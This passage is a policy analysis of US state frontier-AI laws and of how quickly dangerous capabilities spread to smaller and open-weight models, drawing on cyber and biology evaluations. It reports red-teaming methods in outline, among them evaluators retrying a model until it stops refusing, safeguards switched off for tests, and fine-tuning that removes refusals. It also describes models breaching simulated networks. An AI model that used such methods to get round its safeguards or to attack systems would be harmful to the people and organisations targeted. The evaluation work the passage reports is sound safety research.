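New York's drafters were more selective. In January 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to replace the text of the state's 2025 frontier law. Each of its ten findings is closely based on one of California's. Of the six that New York left out, two concern California's working group and one praises whistleblower protections, which S8828 doesn't contain. The other three are finding (k), finding (n) and a general statement about balancing benefits and risks. New York therefore spared smaller companies without giving California's reason for doing so or its warning that they might need regulating later. New York's lawmakers may simply have wanted a shorter list, so the omission doesn't show that they disagreed with the warning.

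| | California SB 53 | New York S8828 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 16 | 10 | None |
| Finding about not burdening smaller companies | Yes | No | No |
| Warning about smaller companies and models behind the frontier | Yes | No | No |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
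| Encourages reports of incidents with models below the threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules cover risks from a frontier developer's smaller models | Yes | No whistleblower rules | No |
| Yearly agency recommendations | On three definitions, by 2027 | On any part of the law, from 2028 | On any part of the law, by 2029 |

As the last row shows, California gave its agency the narrowest instructions, although it is the only one of the three states to warn about smaller models in its law. Officials in New York and Illinois must report on developments relevant to their laws and may recommend any update, which could include covering smaller developers. But neither law requires them to consider this, and both ask for recommended updates only "if any".

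Lawmakers in both states put more effort into tightening the rules for the largest companies. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Levi and colleagues call a significant step beyond the other two laws. Both states give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the article that S8828 would write into state law, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the scheme.

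Cities and counties may have some room to regulate smaller models themselves. SB 53 overrides only those local rules that were adopted since the start of 2025 and concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That clause would not stop San Francisco from regulating a company like Northgate, though other state or federal law might. Illinois drafted a similar restriction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reserves to the state only the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models", at least in the engrossed text, which was printed before final passage.

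## How fast do frontier capabilities reach smaller and cheaper models?

Finding (n) will come true only if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the few companies that reach them first. General ability spreads quickly. In 2026 the best open-weight models did about as well on tests as closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) released four to seven months earlier. Developers also need several times less computation each year to train a model to a given standard, with estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less. There is much less evidence about the skills that worry lawmakers, and most of it concerns cyberattacks.

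### Five ways a capability spreads

Cheaper hardware lets a developer buy more operations for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would still cost $10 million in six or seven years. Hardware alone therefore spreads capabilities slowly, and it does not reduce the number of operations, the measure California's threshold uses.

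Better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. In image recognition, researchers halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. These improvements and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues.

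Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is behind collects many answers from a leading developer's model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without the cost of repeating it.

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use the model without training their own. How soon that happens depends as much on business decisions as on technology. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes Meta backing away from its policy of publishing weights and Baidu starting to publish them after DeepSeek's success. Published models can also be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tom Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte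 per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card.

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by having the model do more work on each question. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long chains of working before they answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives an example from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier, with only about a tenth of the training computation. But the new model costs more to use because it generates many more tokens at a similar price per token, so some of the apparent saving in training is offset by higher costs for users.

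### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of what falling costs do to the competition between large and small developers. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. Those operations then produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Put together:

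p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Small developers therefore reach old capabilities while large developers reach new ones.

Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train and that this cost falls sixfold a year. A company with a $1 billion budget can afford it today. A company with $50 million must wait about 20 months for the cost to fall twentyfold, and a group with $500,000 must wait a little over four years. But by the time the second company can afford the capability, the first company's $1 billion buys what would have cost $20 billion at the start.

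That example assumes that budgets stay the same, but the leaders' budgets have grown. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of talk slides that credits Epoch's data, says spending on the largest training runs grew about threefold a year over a decade. If the leader in the example raised its budget that fast, it would be spending over $6 billion after 20 months, equivalent to about $125 billion at the original prices.

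The basic model also assumes that everyone learns of better algorithms at the same time. In practice, the leaders have become secretive, which slows the followers down. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Published weights have the opposite effect, which the basic model also leaves out. It assumes each developer has only the capabilities it can train for itself, but a developer with $500,000 can download a model that cost someone else $50 million.

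Smaller developers can also catch up if the leaders' performance stops improving because it is near the maximum possible. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage on that task. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover most dangerous capabilities first and smaller developers to reproduce them later, which is close to what California predicted in finding (n).

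### How long does a tenfold saving take?

If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by g^t. A tenfold saving arrives when g^t = 10, so:

t = ln(10) / ln(g) years

A tenfold saving takes about 25 months if *g* is 3, 15 months if it is 6, 10 months if it is 16 and 7 months if it is 60. A hundredfold saving takes twice as long, so lawmakers should expect one after about four years on the lowest estimate and about one year on the highest.

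The same data can yield very different values of *g*, depending on which models are compared. In a table published with a comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 to train DeepSeek-V3 about 21 months later. That is a reduction of just under threefold a year, and the true rate for a fixed capability must be higher because DeepSeek-V3 is the better model. OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, and less than six months later Moonshot came within two points of its score with Kimi K2.5, which took 5.8 × 10^24. That is a reduction of about 170-fold a year. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative", and a single pair of models is weak evidence, but researchers who use many models must also choose what to compare.

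The lowest of the main published estimates comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. As MIRI summarises it, the computation needed in pre-training fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. The estimate therefore excludes improvements in later stages, including the training that produces reasoning models. It also excludes distillation.

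Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what finished models can do. They had to compare models that nobody had run on the same tests, so they gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α depends on how varied a benchmark's questions are. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to training computation *F*:

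C = k log F + b

The number *k* measures how much capability a developer gains by using more computation, and *b* measures how good its methods are. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, a developer relying on computation alone would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much computation each year, to get the same improvement.

The weak point is *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 implies a fourfold saving a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold saving because its smaller *k* means that better methods account for more of the progress. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50. They also excluded distilled models, because a distilled model's total doesn't include the computation used to train its "teacher".

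MIRI's post takes a more direct approach, using a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author listed the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model had, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author calls subjective, was about 60-fold a year.

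| Estimate | What it measured | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Finished models, leaving out distilled ones | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model to reach each score, including distilled ones, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
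| MIRI, weighted average | Same | About 60 times | 7 months |

MIRI measured catching up to the frontier, which is the right measure for finding (n). A legislator who wants to know when a smaller company could reach today's frontier should count distillation, because the company would probably use it. Ho and colleagues mainly tried to isolate the capability gained from better methods for a given amount of computation, which is more useful for forecasting the frontier itself.

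But MIRI's higher number is fragile. At one score level, the minimum computation fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach that level and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation. That drop doesn't reflect a large improvement in training methods during that week. Even without Grok 3, the rate is roughly 3,000-fold a year, based on a handful of models released within seven months of each other. The method also picks the model that used the least computation at each level, so a model whose computation has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. The median is less sensitive to these problems.

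Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, also objected in the comments that developers increasingly tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. He still thought threefold was too low for catching up. The author predicted that by September 29, 2026, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a twentieth of its training computation, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth.

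That forecast is hard to settle, even though its date has passed, because Artificial Analysis changed its index. The DeepSeek model scored 65.9 on the 2025 version, while the best closed model of June 2026 scored only 60 on the version used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). If both forecasters were roughly right, a tenfold saving takes nine to eleven months on a benchmark of this kind. Given Shah's objections, about one to two years seems more sensible for general ability.

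Small developers may benefit less from these savings than large ones. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which most of the pre-training gains of the past decade came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The many innovations that help equally at any size added up to less than a tenfold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that is twice as efficient as an alternative in a tiny training run and a thousand times as efficient in a very large one, so a startup would gain much less from adopting it than Google would.

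### Using a capability is getting cheaper too

Misusing a model usually requires running one rather than training one, so the price of use also affects who has access. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

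Simpler comparisons of the price per token show much steeper falls, with a median of about 37-fold a year in MIRI's post. Gundlach and colleagues got a lower figure because they counted the total cost of completing a benchmark, and newer models often use more tokens to do so. While existing capabilities got cheaper, the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because developers built bigger models that reason for longer.

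The threefold figures for running models and for training them closely match, but this is probably a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that models have become cheaper to use mostly because companies distill each new frontier model into a "mini" version. If so, falling prices partly reflect the frontier companies' own work and do not show that an independent startup could train the same model as cheaply.

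### How much of the catching up is distillation?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. This gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

According to Epoch's essay, poorer companies probably can't close the gap by inventing better methods, since richer ones have more computing power for experiments and can pay researchers more. Copying methods helps them somewhat. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, in some cases with several times less computation. But a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release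 would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders can also copy ideas from the followers.

Distillation looked like the most useful option. The essay tentatively estimates that it lets a company get close to broad frontier ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. In one case, Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat comparable open models after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers changed other things too, so distillation accounts for at most that roughly sixfold saving in tokens.

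Distillation also takes little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from it.

However, smaller models gain less from training on a larger model's outputs. The essay gives scores for R1 and for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. The tests are AIME and MATH, which cover competition mathematics, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

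| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but does only a little better than guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. A legislator therefore can't judge from MATH alone whether a tiny model can replace a large one in science. Expert help with a weapon probably requires a good deal of specialist knowledge, so it may be harder to reproduce in a small model than skill at mathematics problems.

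Leading companies have some control over how quickly followers catch up through distillation. They can withhold their best models or block certain kinds of answer, and followers cannot train on outputs they never see. Leading companies have no such control over followers who catch up by reading published research or buying cheaper chips.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. They took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, using data up to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

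The estimated lag depends on the word "significantly." Because benchmark scores are noisy, Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled their data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This test favors the open model. When they required it to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score.

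The measured gap in ability averaged eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The headline figure of four months may therefore make the open models sound closer than they are.

The best evidence on a potentially dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest closed models of four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

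| Comparison | Period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Published July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

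The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

All these comparisons measure the age of the closed models that open models can now match. Open models could take longer to match the current leader. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It says its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. It also warns against drawing conclusions about skills other than hacking, so these numbers are not estimates of the lag for help with biological weapons.

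### Models that run on a home computer

The leading open-weight models need rented servers or expensive machines, so frontier capabilities take longer to reach someone who wants to run a model at home. A high-end gaming graphics card can hold a model with 9 billion weights, which needs about 18 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

Google released Gemma 2 9B, a model of that size, in June 2024. Epoch AI gives it a score of 119.5, compared with 121.8 for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released a year earlier, and the margins of error overlap. Google used about a fiftieth as much computation to train it. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored higher, at 126, so a year is a low estimate of how long this level of ability took to reach home computers.

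Small models have kept improving since then. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, compared results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 15% in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. Larger models had effectively solved the test by the spring of 2024. The small models' gain is a sign of real progress, but GSM8K's questions are public and developers have had years to train for the test.

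### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

Some of the apparent catching up probably comes from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, as on public ones. Almost doubling Epoch's four-month estimate would suggest a lag of seven or eight months, although the post used different data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on one of Epoch's own tests, which asks models to reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

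Private tests can instead make the gap look too wide. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. If a host runs a model badly, the model will score below its real ability.

Commercial use is another way to measure open models' progress. In the industry newsletter *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. This suggests that the recent progress isn't limited to test scores, though it doesn't show how many months behind the open models are.

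Kimi K3 also shows how uneven the progress can be. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%. In 20 cases the American models, but never Kimi K3, achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control.

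The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why a model with strong general scores did so poorly here. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so any answers Moonshot collected would have included little advanced hacking. The institutes switched off those blocks when they tested the American models, so the tests measured skills that an outsider could not have copied. The result fits this explanation but does not prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills.

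If the explanation is right, the skills that companies block will spread more slowly than general ability, at least where followers depend on distillation. Kimi K3 still acquired some dangerous ability, completing all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Because its weights are published, Moonshot cannot stop anyone from trying repeatedly. If the true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten tries would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. However, the test's ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice the failures.

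## Is a model still dangerous once the frontier has moved past it?

The weights of a published model don't change, so a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network in 2026 can give the same help in 2030. By then, attackers and defenders will both have better models. The older model's absolute danger is what it lets someone do, while its relative danger is what it adds when the same help is available elsewhere and defenders have better models.

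Finding (n) is a prediction about absolute danger. If only relative danger counted, it could hardly come true, because models behind the frontier almost always add little to what the best models already offer. The prediction holds only if an ability that was dangerous when one company had it is still enough to cause a catastrophe once many people have it, despite the defences that exist by then.

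Better defences and alternative sources of help both reduce a model's relative danger, but only better defences prevent attacks. Suppose one company controls a model that can help with attacks, and ten hostile groups can get that help. If each has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 a year. Three years later, several open-weight models provide the same help, 200 groups use it, and better defences have cut each group's chance to 0.2%. The expected number has doubled to 200 × 0.002, or 0.4 a year, even though each group is ten times less likely to succeed. Any one of the open-weight models adds almost nothing to that number, because the groups could switch to another.

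### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Researchers usually call relative danger "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined it for open-weight models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not measured it. For example, a researcher might show that a model accurately answers questions about a dangerous microbe, but not check whether a search engine does too.

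Whether a model seems dangerous can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that developers could use: human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. An open-weight model released today might look dangerous compared with the models of 2023 but harmless compared with one that a rival released last month.

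By October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had referred to competitors' models in this way in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that once a rival has a similar model with weaker protections, keeping their own protections strong does little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely measure a rival's model or its protections well. They also warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total risk grows by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

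Marginal risk is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to release one model than to a legislature deciding whether to cover many. A law applies to every developer above its threshold, so legislators should compare what happens if all of them take precautions with what happens if none do.

### Cyberattack

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so one would expect old models to lose their danger fastest in cyberattacks. The frontier in cyberattacks is also moving very quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded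 in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

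The best open-weight models are well behind the strongest American ones. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, and on that basis UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

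The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does not protect a company whose network resembles The Last Ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in its latest annual report that much infrastructure still has basic security problems that are decades old. Energy companies and other critical services run old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. An attacker who can choose among thousands of targets needs only a model that can breach the weakest of them.

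The Last Ones probably makes Kimi K3 look more dangerous than it is. Its network has no defenders and includes an intentional route for the attacker, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's 70 shorter tasks avoid some of these problems by testing skills separately. They range in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what takes a security specialist more than ten years to learn. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on these tasks held at all four difficulty levels, though the top level has only eight tasks. Refusals barely slowed the testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined a task, AISI got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

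Real attacks are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attackers recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It does not name the models involved, so we cannot tell whether a model behind the frontier was enough.

### Can small models repeat a frontier model's discoveries?

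When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. AISLE, an AI security company, tested whether cheaper models could find two of the flaws Anthropic had described. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE showed eight models only the faulty code from the FreeBSD operating system, with some background on what it did. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses just 3.6 billion weights per token. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

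Fort also gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each, to see whether they would still report a flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised every time that the code was safe, and three of the others reported a flaw every time. Errors like these would make a model much less useful for searching a large program. If one function in 10,000 is faulty, and a model flags it along with 1% of the sound ones, someone has to sort through about 100 false reports to find the real one.

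Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a more demanding test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The company gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times each, and then repeated the test with only the faulty function. The table shows how often four of the models named the faulty FreeBSD function as their main finding. It leaves out DeepSeek's R1 because that model's results differ between Semgrep's text and its data.

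| Model | Given the whole file | Given only the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus (open-source, according to Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The right-hand column overstates the models' ability, because naming the faulty function is easy when there is only one function to name. No model explained the flaw completely in either version.

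Fort's test therefore shows that small models can analyse some serious flaws once someone has pointed them to the right place. It does not show that they can find those flaws in a large program or turn them into working attacks, and Fort does not claim that it does. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* stresses how much context the models received. Semgrep's results also suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of other closed models in April, as well as open ones. Both companies had a commercial interest in the question. AISLE argued that a good security system matters more than the model inside it. Semgrep, which sells conventional software for narrowing the search, found that models did better when such software was used first.

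Fort's conditions do resemble one real situation, the period after a software company publishes a fix. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new and see roughly where the flaw was. A cheap model could help an attacker understand the flaw and attack organisations that haven't installed the fix. Sub-frontier models may therefore remain a threat to organisations that are slow to install fixes, long after more careful ones have stopped worrying about them.

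### Biological weapons

Defending against disease takes longer than defending computer systems. Even if an AI model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Progress at the frontier therefore reduces the danger from an older model less in biology than in computer security. It is less clear whether any model gives enough practical help to cause a catastrophe.

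Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The study assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are little help in judging what a model can do after someone removes the refusals.

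The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser and, separately, on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

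The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 overall and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either biology or hacking.

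SB 53 would not require OpenAI to run such a test on a similar model today. The model uses 5.1 billion weights per token, so by the usual rule of thumb OpenAI would have needed more than 3,000 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations. It is one of the leading companies' cheaper models, which finding (n) includes.

Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, and found that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss-120b. They did not give the other models the same dangerous training, however, and acknowledged that this underestimated what those models could do. gpt-oss-120b therefore probably added even less risk than the comparison suggests, but the absolute danger is more worrying because the models already in circulation were probably more capable than their scores indicate.

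The study is also more than a year old. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models lag by months in biology, as they do in general ability, some of them have probably reached ChatGPT Agent's level by now, though this is only a guess.

Biological knowledge, at least, is no longer confined to the newest models. Leading models first matched experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later outscored them by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Removing this knowledge may be difficult. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology data sets it used to train gpt-oss-120b, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model trained on the full data sets.

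Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested in a trial published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone on tasks that together resembled a virology procedure. About 5% of those with AI models completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

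The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. With about 76 people in each group, even ten successes with AI and five without would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17). The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who might know how to use better answers.

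The trial used older models, so it is less relevant to the frontier of late 2026 but quite relevant to finding (n). Today's best open-weight models are probably at least as capable as the closed models Hong and colleagues used, so the trial gives a rough idea of the least help a novice could now get from a downloaded model. A trial with those newer models could well have a different result.

### Are specialised biological models covered by the finding?

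Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. The rule of thumb puts its training at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold. Researchers use such models to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. In principle, someone could misuse the same abilities to make a harmful organism more dangerous.

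A better chatbot doesn't make a specialized model like Evo 2 obsolete, because the two do different things. Evo 2 needs very little computation by the standards of the frontier laws, but it was among the most advanced models in its field when it appeared.

SB 53 probably does not cover Evo 2, though the point is debatable. Its developers call it a foundation model, but the statutory definition has three parts. Evo 2 probably meets the requirement that a model be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A court might call its training data broad because they come from every branch of life, or narrow because they contain only DNA. The hardest requirement to meet is that a model be designed for general output, since Evo 2 writes only DNA sequences and cannot produce an essay or a computer program.

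If so, finding (n) does not address specialised biological models, although Newsom had worried about small specialised systems in his veto message. Even lowering the computing threshold to 10^24 operations would not cover them, so legislators would have to write a new definition.

General models behind the frontier could still add to the risk, because they can help an inexperienced person use a specialised model. Williams and colleagues point out that people can sometimes do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Testing each model separately would miss this added risk.

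### Loss of control

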